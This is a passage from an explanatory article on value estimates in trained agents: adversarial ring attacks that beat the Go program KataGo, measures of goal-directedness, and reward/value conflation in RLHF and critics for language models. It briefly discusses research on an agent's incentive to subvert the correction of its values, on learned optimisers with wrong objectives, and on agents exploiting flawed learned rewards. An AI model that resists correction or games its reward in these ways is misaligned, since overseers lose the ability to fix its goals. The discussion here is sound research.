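KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won again with a slightly different ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later KataGo networks and tried two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was to train the adversary and KataGo in turn for nine rounds. The second was to replace KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small local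 patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Two of the table's results for the December 2023 network come from *Beyond the Board*, the non-profit FAR.AI's account of the same research.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
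| | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| The same defence, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| | 65,536 | 27% |
| The same defence, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence faced a newly trained adversary, and some adversaries had more training than others, so comparing the rows isn't a fair way to rank the defences. Within each group, though, more search always lowered the adversary's win rate, especially after KataGo had trained on rings. This suggests that search works best when the value estimate is already partly right.

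All the attacks in the table use some form of ring, and humans find the differences between them minor. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a ring, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but did worse than the ring attacks as search increased. Because the vision transformer had the same weakness, they doubt that convolutional networks are the cause. They suspect the cause is self-play, since a program that only plays opponents of equal strength may never have to learn to judge these rings.

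*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports more success with a network that combines both designs. The network cut the average probability of falling for the ring attack from 70% to 24%. This improvement may not last, since Tseng and colleagues' defences also looked much stronger until someone trained a new adversary against them.

Professional players now know about the weakness. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, August 2026) reports that Ke Jie, a former world champion, said in a livestream that people can beat the best programs by deliberately playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves, even after giving the program nine stones. He didn't present a test of the method, but Wang and colleagues' expert had already won a game with the same handicap.

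## When is a wrong value estimate a wrong goal, and when only a mistake?

KataGo loses to ring attacks because its value network misjudges certain positions, and nobody would conclude that losing is its goal. When the corridor agent walks away from the moved coin to the empty cell 4, it seems much more natural to say that it is pursuing a wrong goal. Both programs act on wrong value estimates, and for either one we could invent a reward that would make those estimates correct. Researchers have proposed several ways to distinguish wrong goals from mistakes, but none works for every kind of agent.

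### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by comparing two explanations of what a program does. It might be an agent, which pursues some reward, or a device, which follows a fixed rule without pursuing anything. They borrow this contrast from earlier work by Laurent Orseau and colleagues. If $\tau$ is the record of one run, the two explanations give it the probabilities

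$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

The sums are over candidate reward functions $R$ on the left and candidate rules $d$ on the right. The prior $\eta$ is the probability a researcher gives each candidate before seeing the run. A policy counts as misgeneralising its goal if it earns little of the intended reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average over its runs. The rewards that best explain the behaviour are those with the highest probability after the run, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to $p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$.

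The team tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with four kinds of scripted run. Every accessible square was a possible goal, with equal prior probability. A device could react only to what lay directly ahead of it, such as a wall or an empty square. Both kinds of candidate could also move randomly. In the table, a smaller number means a better explanation.

| Scripted behaviour | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of being an agent |
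|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random unless it meets a memorised path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The definition separated goal misgeneralisation (the second row) from capability failure (the third), though these were scripts the researchers wrote as clear examples. They acknowledge that choosing a useful prior over goals is hard and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

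The corridor shows how much the prior matters. Suppose an agent starts in cell 2 and takes two steps to the right. The possible goals are the two ends, and the possible devices are "always left" and "always right". Each candidate takes a random step with some probability, and we average over all values of that probability from 0 to 1. A candidate that favours going right gives the run a probability of 7/12, and one that favours going left gives it 1/12. The agent and device explanations both average 1/3, so they tie. If we add cell 1 to the possible goals, the agent explanation falls to 1/4, and the device explanation now fits the same two steps better. A winding maze makes the result less sensitive to such choices, because few simple rules would get through it.

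The formal definition also has a gap. When KataGo loses to the adversary, it earns a low reward, and its skilful moves fit "trying to win" far better than any simple rule, so the case meets both conditions if they are taken literally. Langosco and colleagues' informal definition excludes it, because the agent must appear to optimise a reward other than the intended one. A researcher using the formal definition would therefore also need to check that the most probable reward isn't the intended one. Langosco and colleagues do note that settings with several agents don't fit the framework naturally.

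Even with that check, the definition depends only on the agent's behavior, so it can't distinguish a corridor agent that wants to reach cell 4 from one that wrongly expects a coin there.

### Correct for which world?

Two alignment researchers, Steven Byrnes and Abram Demski, have discussed this difference between wants and expectations. In March 2021 Byrnes posted *My AGI Threat Model*, about the risks of a future system that plans with a learned world model and a learned value function. One of his worries was that the value function might differ from the reward function.

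Demski replied in the comments that a value function is supposed to differ from the reward function. If the reward is for being high up, someone near the top of a slide is earning a lot of reward, but the position has little value because they will soon be at the bottom. In his view, a value function is aligned with a reward function if it solves the Bellman equation for that reward and the agent's world model, or ideally the actual world. Byrnes agreed that he should have compared the value function with the expected sum of rewards.

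It matters a lot whether we check the value estimates against the agent's model or the actual world. Suppose the coin has moved to cell 0, but the agent's model still has it in cell 4. The old values of 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10 are wrong in the actual corridor, but they solve the Bellman equation for the intended reward in the agent's model. The agent's mistake is therefore in its model of the world.

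This suggests testing an agent by correcting its model and checking whether its values still fit. The planner that knew cell 4 was empty but kept its old state values fails this test, because its values are wrong even under its own model. The test doesn't work for an agent that is greedy in $\hat Q$, because such an agent has no separate model to correct.

Demski and Byrnes still disagreed about what a value function is. Demski treated it as a forecast, which can be right or wrong. Byrnes pointed out that it also decides which plan the agent carries out, and so acts as the agent's utility function. He compared reward to an outside party that occasionally edits this utility function. On his view, an agent with a wrong estimate actually wants the wrong thing until the next edit.

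For a simple agent, we would predict the same actions whether we called a wrong value estimate a wrong goal or a mistake. The predictions differ for an agent that can foresee its own training. If it treats its value estimates as forecasts of reward, it has reason to welcome a correction, because better forecasts would help it get more reward. But a correction would make an agent that treats them as what it wants pursue something else, and Byrnes lists the incentive to subvert the editing process among the problems with such a system.

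Demski later proposed a stricter standard, that a value function should predict reliably well and have at most a very low probability of being catastrophically wrong. He suggested that the estimate should be closer to the true value function than any altered version that would have catastrophic consequences, but said this was only a rough idea. The corridor table with 12.29 in cell 0 shows why he wanted more than a low average error. Its average error was tiny, but an agent starting in cell 1 would never reach the coin.

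Byrnes replied that even this might not be the right framing. Suppose an agent does nothing whenever every available action has a negative estimated value. If it gave every catastrophic action a negative value, it would be safe from catastrophe, however inaccurate its other estimates were. Its values could then be far from the intended ones and it would still be safe, though it might not be very useful.

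### What reward does to a trained policy

Reward can change an agent's values without making the agent value reward itself. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this is what usually happens. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without the reward.

Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button when the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later works out that the button produces reward, it has no reason to press it, because training never strengthened decisions based on pressing the button. One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies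 reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object, training also favours agents that reach red objects.

Turner also argues that we shouldn't read a reward function as a measure of how good outcomes are, because its role in training is to change the network. In a note added in September 2023, he limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust the policy directly without a model of the environment. He expects the main lessons to apply more widely, but says the choice of algorithm might matter. He expects capable agents to care about reward to some extent, as some people do.

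Within that scope, Turner's argument fits the CoinRun actor well. The actor doesn't choose its moves by forecasting reward, so it can run past the coin without having made a mistaken forecast. The greedy corridor agent is outside the scope, because it chooses moves using value estimates that training fits to future reward. Suppose the coin in cell 4 stops giving reward and entering the empty cell 0 starts to give a reward of 10. If the agent keeps learning and explores enough, it will eventually leave the coin and go to cell 0, as a reward optimizer would. If its training has stopped, it will keep walking to the coin. Two agents with the same value table can therefore differ in whether they follow reward, depending on whether they are still learning.

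A mistake can also hide a wrong goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) considers trained systems that search for ways to achieve an internal objective. It uses the term "approximate alignment" for an objective that is close to the intended one but differs because the network can't represent the intended one perfectly. In "suboptimality alignment", the objective is wrong, but some flaw in the system's reasoning makes it behave well in training. For example, a robot might want as little matter as possible to exist and believe that cleaning destroys dirt. It would clean well until it learned that cleaning only moves the dirt, so correcting its mistake would make its behaviour worse.

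These categories apply only to systems with an internal search. Langosco and colleagues note that goal misgeneralisation can happen without such a search, and that their experiments don't show whether their agents used one.

### Measuring goal-directedness

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a way to measure how strongly an agent's behaviour suggests any goal at all. It treats a policy as goal-directed if the policy is nearly optimal for many reward functions, especially sparse ones, which reward only a few things.

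Uniform reward sampling is one way to calculate such a measure. A program repeatedly draws random rewards and finds an optimal policy for each draw. A policy's score is how often this process produces it, divided by how often picking policies at random would. Scores above 1 suggest that the policy is typical of agents that maximise a reward.

How goal-directed a policy looks can depend on the kind of reward considered. Suppose an agent can stay in its room or switch between rooms A and B, which allows four policies. Each reward function gives 1 for one of the four possible moves, counting staying as a move. If the reward is for staying in A, the best policy is to go to A and stay. If it is for moving from A to B, the best policy is to shuttle, because the agent has to return to A before it can earn the reward again. Shuttling is also best if the reward is for moving from B to A. It is therefore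 optimal for half of the reward functions, and a random pick would select it a quarter of the time, so its score is 1/2 divided by 1/4, or 2. Going to A and staying there scores only 1. If the reward is instead for being in a particular room, shuttling scores 0 and going to A and staying scores 2. The agent that shuttles between cells 2 and 3 could likewise look very goal-directed or not at all.

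MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from a particular utility function and measure how well it predicts the agent's actions. This follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. For a single decision with $n$ options, they assume that an agent with utility $U$ picks option $d$ with a probability $p_\beta(d)$ proportional to $e^{\beta U(d)}$. The number $\beta$ is higher for agents that pursue $U$ more reliably. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

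$$\text{MEG}_U = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\log p_\beta(d) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\Big],$$

where the average is over the options the agent actually chooses. This is the improvement over random guessing. A mouse that chooses between left and right and heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores $\log 2$, or 0.69. Rescaling the utility or adding a constant to it doesn't affect the score.

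An agent that is optimal for one goal can appear to have a narrower one. MacDermott and colleagues studied optimal agents in a small grid and enlarged the goal from one square to four. A larger goal was easier to reach, so reaching it was weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit, and the true reward's score fell. But the best-fitting utility they found still scored high. The agents always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility that rewarded only those squares described their behavior better than the true reward did.

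We can apply MEG to the corridor by treating a run from cell 2 as one choice between the two ends. Suppose the agent always goes right, and the coin's position varies between runs.

| Runs with the coin at the right-hand end | Score for "reach the coin" | Score for "reach the right-hand end" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In the last row, "reach the coin" scores highly because $\beta$ can be negative, so consistently avoiding something scores as highly as consistently seeking it. If the coin is always on the left, we can't tell whether the agent wants the right-hand end or dislikes coins. The score can distinguish these explanations only if the coin's position varies.

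### One reward across many environments

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals might predict behaviour well across distribution shifts, while spurious ones predict it only in particular circumstances. They leave this idea to future work. By this standard, the reward implied by an agent's value estimates would count as a goal if it predicts the agent's behaviour in many environments.

Two of the maze experiments came close to testing this. Brown and Young's scores for objects usually predicted their agents' choices between new pairs, which supports describing the agents as having stable preferences. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze, a preference for yellow no longer predicted many agents' choices when the line was green instead of red. An inability to see red was the better explanation because it fit the agents' choices with both lines.

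The shuttling agent fails the test. Its implied reward included 2.2 for each step that began in cell 3. Suppose the corridor has eight cells, with the coin in cell 7 and the values again 3 too high everywhere else. The old implied reward predicts a return to cell 3, but the agent actually shuttles between cells 5 and 6, beside the coin. Each new corridor needs a new implied reward, whereas one mistake, overvaluing every state except the end by 3, explains the agent's behavior in all of them. It makes more sense to say that the agent is mistaken than that it likes cell 3.

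KataGo fails for a similar reason. A desire to have its rings captured would explain its losses to the adversary, but it would also predict that KataGo tries to lose rings against ordinary opponents. KataGo usually wins those games. "Tries to win but misjudges rings" fits both. (More search reduced its losses, but this isn't decisive, because two steps of lookahead also sent the corridor agent to the moved coin.)

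The agent that collected useless spare keys is harder to classify. It might want keys for their own sake, or it might be overestimating what they will bring. In either case it would collect spare keys in any similar maze, so testing it in more of them wouldn't show which explanation is right. Letting the agent keep learning in mazes where most keys are useless, and seeing how quickly it stops collecting them, would be more informative. The agent also tried to reach the key icons on the screen, which is easier to explain as a mistake about what counts as a key.

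The answer can also depend on which environments we test. "10 for entering cell 4" predicts the greedy corridor agent's path wherever the coin is, which suggests a goal. But the same reward wrongly predicts that the agent will use the new door from cell 0 to cell 3, so the test should allow for what the agent knows. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), for example, assesses behaviour relative to the agent's beliefs. It also lists the strong assumptions under which behavioural experiments could identify a goal, even in principle: the observer must see everything relevant and be able to design new environments, and the agent must act optimally and generalise perfectly. Trained agents rarely meet the last two conditions, and we most want to understand the ones that fail after a distribution shift.

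Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. One of their reasons is that we can always describe a goal in more detail. If a mouse runs to some cheese, it might want that piece, any cheese or just something to eat, and each answer raises further questions. In their view, a score shows only how well a chosen description fits a system. They also doubt that looking inside a system can settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and classifiers that saw only the networks' weights couldn't tell which task each had learned. Because the classifiers saw only weights, this is weak evidence against looking inside a network while it runs, as Mini and colleagues did to find the channels that tracked the cheese.

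Rajcic and Søgaard's argument about detail is stronger, but it doesn't make every description equally good. "Reach the end wall" and "move right" both described the CoinRun actor at first, but only "move right" still did after the researchers made the wall passable. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions.

A fixed false belief, such as expecting a coin in cell 4, will pass the test just as a goal would. We can tell them apart only by giving the agent evidence that the cell is empty and seeing whether its behavior changes. An agent that has stopped learning and has no model to update can't respond to that evidence, so it will act the same way whether we call its error a wrong goal or a mistake.

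## Where do value estimates enter the training of language models?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the terms we used for the corridor, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the same text with that token added. The reward usually comes only when the response is complete. Unlike the greedy corridor agent, a language model doesn't normally consult a separate value estimate before each action. But value estimates can enter the reward that trains the model, and some training methods use them to decide which tokens to encourage. Programs that search among a model's partial answers also use them.

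### Rewards learned from human choices

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two responses, or two short clips of an agent's behaviour, and pick the better one. Engineers fit a network called a reward model to these choices, then train the agent to score highly on it. The usual method assumes that people compare the total reward within each clip. If $\hat r$ is the learned reward, the probability that a person chooses clip $h$ over clip $h'$ is

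$$p(h \text{ over } h') = \sigma\Big(\sum_{h} \hat r - \sum_{h'} \hat r\Big),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the difference into a probability.

People also think about what will happen after the clip ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. If she eats them for her health, an assistant that assumes she likes the taste will cook more vegetables when she would rather have a healthier kind of ice cream.

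The same thing can happen in the corridor. Suppose a person compares a step right from cell 2 with a step left. Neither step reaches the coin, so both have a true reward of 0, but the person picks the step right because it leads towards the coin. A reward model that assumes people compare only rewards has to make cell 3 more rewarding than cell 1. Now suppose the coin still gives 10, but entering any other cell gives a reward equal to that cell's value. Taking the coin from cell 3 gives 10 and ends the episode. Moving back and forth between cells 2 and 3 gives 9 and 10 in turn, for a discounted total of about 95, so the best policy never takes the coin. (Potential-based shaping avoids this by charging the agent for leaving a good cell.)

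### How a little value can spoil a reward

Marklund and colleagues call this mistake conflation. They define it for tasks where the aim is the highest average reward per step, without discounting. Value here means relative value: the total by which future rewards from a state exceed what the agent would get by earning its long-run average at every step. If $V$ is the relative value under the best policy, a learned reward $\hat r$ conflates reward and value to degree $\beta$ when

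$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V$$

for some positive $c$, some constant $k$ and some $\beta$ above 0 and at most 1. The numbers $c$ and $k$ only rescale and shift the reward, which doesn't change which policy is best. At $\beta = 1$, the learned reward is simply the value.

Their example has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, an instrumental goal with a reward of −1, and a terminal goal with a large reward $M$. An agent that chooses "move" in the common state reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise remains where it is. Moving from the instrumental goal always leads to the terminal goal, and from there the agent returns to the common state. The agent can also choose to stay in the common state or at the instrumental goal indefinitely.

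With $M = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 1/15$, an agent that always moves spends an average of 15 steps in the common state, then one at each goal. It collects a reward of 19 every 17 steps on average, or about 1.12 per step, the best possible average. The worst possible average is −1, from staying at the instrumental goal forever.

Only differences in relative value matter, so we can set the value of the common state to 0. The terminal goal gives 20, which is 18.88 above the average, and then returns the agent to the common state, so its value is 18.88. The instrumental goal gives −1, which is 2.12 below the average, and leads to the terminal goal, so its value is 16.76. Mixing 15% of these values into the reward gives the last column:

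| State | True reward | Relative value | Learned reward, $\beta = 0.15$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16.76 | 1.66 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.88 | 19.83 |

The learned reward is still far higher for the terminal goal than for the instrumental one. But an agent that always moves now averages (1.66 + 19.83)/17 = 1.26 per step, while one that stays at the instrumental goal gets 1.66. The best policy for the learned reward is therefore to stay, which is the worst possible policy for the true reward. The best policy changes from moving to staying at a $\beta$ of about 0.126. With less conflation, the agent keeps moving and the error does no harm.

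Theorem 1 of the paper shows that, however small we make the minimum degree of conflation $\beta_*$, any policy that maximises the learned reward has a true average of −1 if $M is large enough and $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The proof shows that $M > 9/\beta_*^2$ and $\varepsilon < \beta_*/3$ are sufficient. For a $\beta_*$ of 0.1, that means an $M$ above 900 and an $\varepsilon$ below 1/30. The slighter the conflation, the more extreme the task must therefore be for the result to be disastrous.

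Theorem 2 shows how ordinary reward learning can completely conflate reward with value. It assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends. It also assumes that each pair of clips shows two different next states from the same starting state, that the comparisons link all the states, and that there is unlimited data. The starting state contributes equally to both clips, so people's choices depend on the difference in value between the two next states. The reward model predicts those choices from the difference in learned reward. Fitting the model makes the two differences equal, so the learned reward is the value plus a constant.

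Theorem 3 applies this to the three-state task. If people's values are correct, the learned reward leads to the worst policy whenever

$$M > \frac{1+\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2}{1-\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 1/15$, any $M$ above about 1.08 is enough.

Marklund and colleagues, who published the paper at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, say that longer clips would produce a mixture of reward and value rather than pure value. They think their definition is probably too strict for real reward models, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of the two. They expect trouble where states with high reward are hard to revisit but states with low reward and high value are easy to revisit. They leave a theorem for more complex environments to future work.

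Marklund and colleagues' clearest real case comes from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a reward learned from human choices climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), use the same case to illustrate conflation. In another game, *Private Eye*, the agent kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding. It sometimes jumped and missed, which Marklund and colleagues attribute to a different fault, a learned reward for almost catching him.

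An agent stuck on the ladder isn't showing goal misgeneralisation, because its reward is wrong. Training on more varied levels could help the CoinRun agent, whose reward was correct, but not an agent whose reward favours the ladder in every level.

### When a language model's reward contains value

Whether conflation causes problems in a language model depends on how training uses the learned reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that the developers of ChatGPT and several similar systems treated each response as a separate task, even within a longer conversation. Training then aims to produce the response with the highest score, without counting later turns. If people prefer a response because it will make the rest of the conversation go well, this is a sensible way to use the learned scores,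 just as the corridor agent is right to choose the action with the highest $\hat Q$. Each task has only one score, so the model can't collect the same score again and again by repeating a loop.

Adding up such scores over many turns is riskier. Knox and colleagues study a slightly different case, in which people judge each action by how far it falls short of the best one, so the reward model learns the optimal advantage, $Q^* - V^*$. In the corridor, this is 0 for every step right and between −0.73 and −1.9 for a step left. The account of shaping showed that these values work well as a reward if they are exact.

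But people's choices between clips of equal length don't determine the zero point of the scores, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the comparison unchanged. Suppose every learned advantage in the corridor is 2 too high. Taking the coin from cell 3 gives 2 and ends the episode, while moving back and forth between cells 3 and 2 gives 0.1 and 2 in turn, for a discounted total of 10. An agent that maximises the sum of these scores won't take the coin, but one that picks the highest score in each cell still will, because the constant doesn't change which action scores highest.

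Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds with simulated preferences. They predicted that an agent would avoid ending the episode if some loop had a positive total score and would seek to end it if every loop had a negative one. In 75 of 1,080 runs, using the scores as rewards gave a different result from choosing the highest-scoring action directly, and 73 of those differences fit the prediction. They didn't train any language models. In their argument about ChatGPT, they reinterpret an existing method, and the program would be the same under either interpretation.

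People's expectations can also be wrong. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) imagine someone who wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a grid but wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge reappears on the right. This person may prefer a clip of the robot going left. If the reward model is trained using the correct map, on the assumption that the person knows it too, it will assign reward to something on the left.

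Marklund and Van Roy fit a reward and a separate value to people's choices between clips, so that the mistaken belief can go into the value. They prove that if the reward and value together reproduce the choices, the reward ranks whole futures correctly, under two assumptions about how the choices relate to people's preferences over those futures. Comparisons between clips that end in the same state help separate the reward from the value, because the value of the final state cancels. For tasks such as mathematics, developers can avoid the problem by using a program that checks the final answer, since no human forecast enters the reward.

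### What the critic does

A value estimate can affect training through a critic, even when the reward is correct. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the critic for a language model is usually a copy of the model, with the part that scores tokens replaced by one that outputs a single number. It estimates the reward the finished response will earn, given the text so far. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, this is an estimate of the probability that the answer will be correct.

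Training uses the critic's value estimates to decide which tokens to credit. Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.4 before a step in a solution and 0.7 after it, perhaps because the step resembles ones from successful solutions, but the final answer is wrong and earns a reward of 0. If training relies on the critic alone, the step has an advantage of 0.7 − 0.4 = +0.3 and becomes more likely. If training relies on the outcome, the advantage is 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 and the step becomes less likely.

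PPO mixes these calculations using a number called $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, only the actual outcome counts, and the critic's estimate serves as a baseline. An error in the baseline makes updates noisier but doesn't change their average direction, because the baseline is the same whichever token comes next. At lower values of $\lambda$, the critic's estimates of later states also count. These depend on the token, so a critic that overvalues a proxy could bias the language model toward that proxy. Developers normally discard the critic after training, but its effects on the language model remain.

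Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) calculates advantages without a critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward from each one's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. If two of eight responses are correct, every token in those two gets an advantage of about 1.7, and every token in the others gets about −0.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the rewards don't change the model. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, report that developers of open-source models largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, performed well.

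GRPO still uses something like a value estimate, since the average reward of the group is a rough estimate of the prompt's value. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites a proof that GRPO implicitly computes a value-like quantity, but adds that this can't fully explain the success of reinforcement learning in language models, because other methods also do well. Because the group average comes from fresh samples for each prompt, it can't carry an error learned on one prompt over to another, as a critic can.

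### How accurate are the critics?

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) compared a critic's estimates with the true values. They took partial solutions to competition mathematics problems, had the model finish each one 256 times, and used the share of correct answers as the true value. This comparison is unusually easy for language models because a program can return to any point in a response by feeding the same text back in.

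The critic of a model with 7 billion parameters was within 0.05 of this figure for at most about 65% of steps, and for fewer early in training. Because the figure itself is imprecise, even a perfect critic would miss by more than 0.05 about one time in nine when the true chance is 0.5. In a second test, the critic valued five sampled next steps, and for most of training it picked out the best one little more often than chance. Yet the share of variance the critics explained, a standard measure of critic quality, was between 0.7 and 0.9, which suggested that they were well trained. A critic could probably score that high by telling easy problems from hard ones, even if it couldn't tell a good step from a bad one.

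The critic's errors also grew as solutions went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data closely enough for the critic to rely on memorization, while later steps are more varied. This would be a small distribution shift within each response, but they didn't test this hypothesis.

To measure the effect of these errors, the researchers replaced the critic with the average result of nine extra completions from each step and kept the rest of PPO unchanged. The 7-billion-parameter model reached PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer updates and about two thirds of the time, even though each update took longer. A smaller model needed nine times fewer updates. Since the runs differed only in how they estimated value, this is good evidence that critic errors hinder a language model's learning.

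Two methods from 2025, VC-PPO and VAPO, tried to make critics more reliable for long responses. With a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95, the weight on the actual outcome at the start of a 1,000-token response is less than $10^{-22}$, so the critic decides almost everything. VAPO instead raises $\lambda$ with the length of the response, $H$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha H}.$$

For long responses, the weight on the outcome at the first token is then about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, or 0.14 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.51 for $\alpha = 1.5$. Developers can also train the critic entirely on actual outcomes while the actor still relies partly on the critic.

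Critics trained on outcomes have a problem of their own. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found that the true chance of success often changes sharply from one step to the next while the critic's estimate stays nearly flat. They call this value flattening. One cause they propose is that every token in a response has the same target, the final reward $R$. If $v_t$ is the estimate at token $t$ and $\bar v$ is the average over a response of $T$ tokens, the critic's loss is

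$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2.$$

The last term penalises any variation within the response. For a successful response, estimates of 0.2 and 0.8 have a loss of 0.34, while two estimates of 0.5 have a loss of 0.25. Averaged over unlimited data, the true values would still have the lowest loss, so this penalty can be the full explanation only if training falls short of that ideal. Li and colleagues also found that neighbouring tokens, whose contexts are almost identical, push the critic's weights in nearly the same direction. When they trained the critic on only three well-separated points in each response, its mean squared error fell by 36% at points 30% of the way through a response, by 11% at 60% of the way and by 21% at 90%. The language models trained with this critic also improved.

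A flat critic is less worrying than the CoinRun critic as a source of proxy goals, because it mostly fails to credit good steps, whereas the CoinRun critic gave a high value to a particular wrong thing. Li and colleagues show some cases where the estimate moves in the opposite direction from the true value, but they don't report whether any feature of the text explains them.

### When a critic is worth having

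Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when each update used few responses. With larger batches, GRPO matched PPO and often outperformed versions that relied heavily on the critic. On short mathematics problems with about 1,000 responses per update, GRPO outperformed the most critic-reliant version but only matched the others.

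Their explanation separates noise from bias. Let $c$ measure how closely a method's average update points in the direction that would raise the true reward fastest, with 1 for a perfect match. Let $\nu$ measure how noisy the updates are and $B$ be the number of responses in a batch. The expected match for one update is then roughly

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

Suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, while GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1000$. With a batch of 100 responses, PPO scores 0.57 and GRPO scores 0.30. With 10,000, PPO scores 0.80 and GRPO scores 0.95. Their scores are equal at 1,500 responses. A larger batch averages out noise, but it can't correct a critic that consistently pushes the model in a slightly wrong direction.

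This fits the finding in *Bringing Value Models Back* that methods with a value model need less data than those without one. Critics remain useful when responses take a lot of computation to generate, as they do for agents that work through long tasks. In Wei and colleagues' experiments on such agents, which worked on the command line, GRPO matched PPO only at about 2,000 responses per update. However, they ran each of those experiments with one training seed. They also gave their critics information that the language model couldn't see, such as reference solutions in the mathematics experiments, and critics without it might do worse.

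### Scoring the steps of a solution

Developers can also use a value estimate after training, to choose among a model's answers. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the result. The step score is often closer to a value than to a reward, despite the model's name. Li and Li define it as the probability, on a transformed scale, that the model will reach the correct answer after taking the step. They prove that, for an ideal model that usually follows a correct step with another correct one, the score rises with each correct step and falls with each wrong one.

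They tested their scores by sampling many complete solutions to each problem and keeping the one with the highest score. On 500 competition mathematics problems, with solutions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, this method reached 51.4% accuracy, compared with 39.8% for models that classify each step as right or wrong. A program can also use such scores before a solution is finished, by extending only the highest-scoring partial solutions. Kazemnejad and colleagues note that several projects have adapted AlphaZero's search to language models in this way.

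When a value estimate is used to choose among solutions, its errors directly affect the output, and comparing more solutions makes it more likely that the chosen one was overestimated. If the estimate ranked next steps as poorly as the critic in *VinePPO*, a search would do little better than picking steps at random. Process reward models are trained differently, however, and may rank steps better.

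Using the same scores as training rewards brings back conflation. If the reward for each good step is its chance of success, then at 0.9 per step, ten steps earn 9 and three earn 2.7, so a model could increase its reward by adding unnecessary steps. Rewarding the change in the score at each step avoids this, for the same reason shaping does.

### Output scores as an implicit Q-function

Rafailov and colleagues argued in 2024 that a language model doesn't need a separate value network, because its own output scores define an implicit Q-function. The argument starts from a common feature of training, a penalty for drifting away from the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

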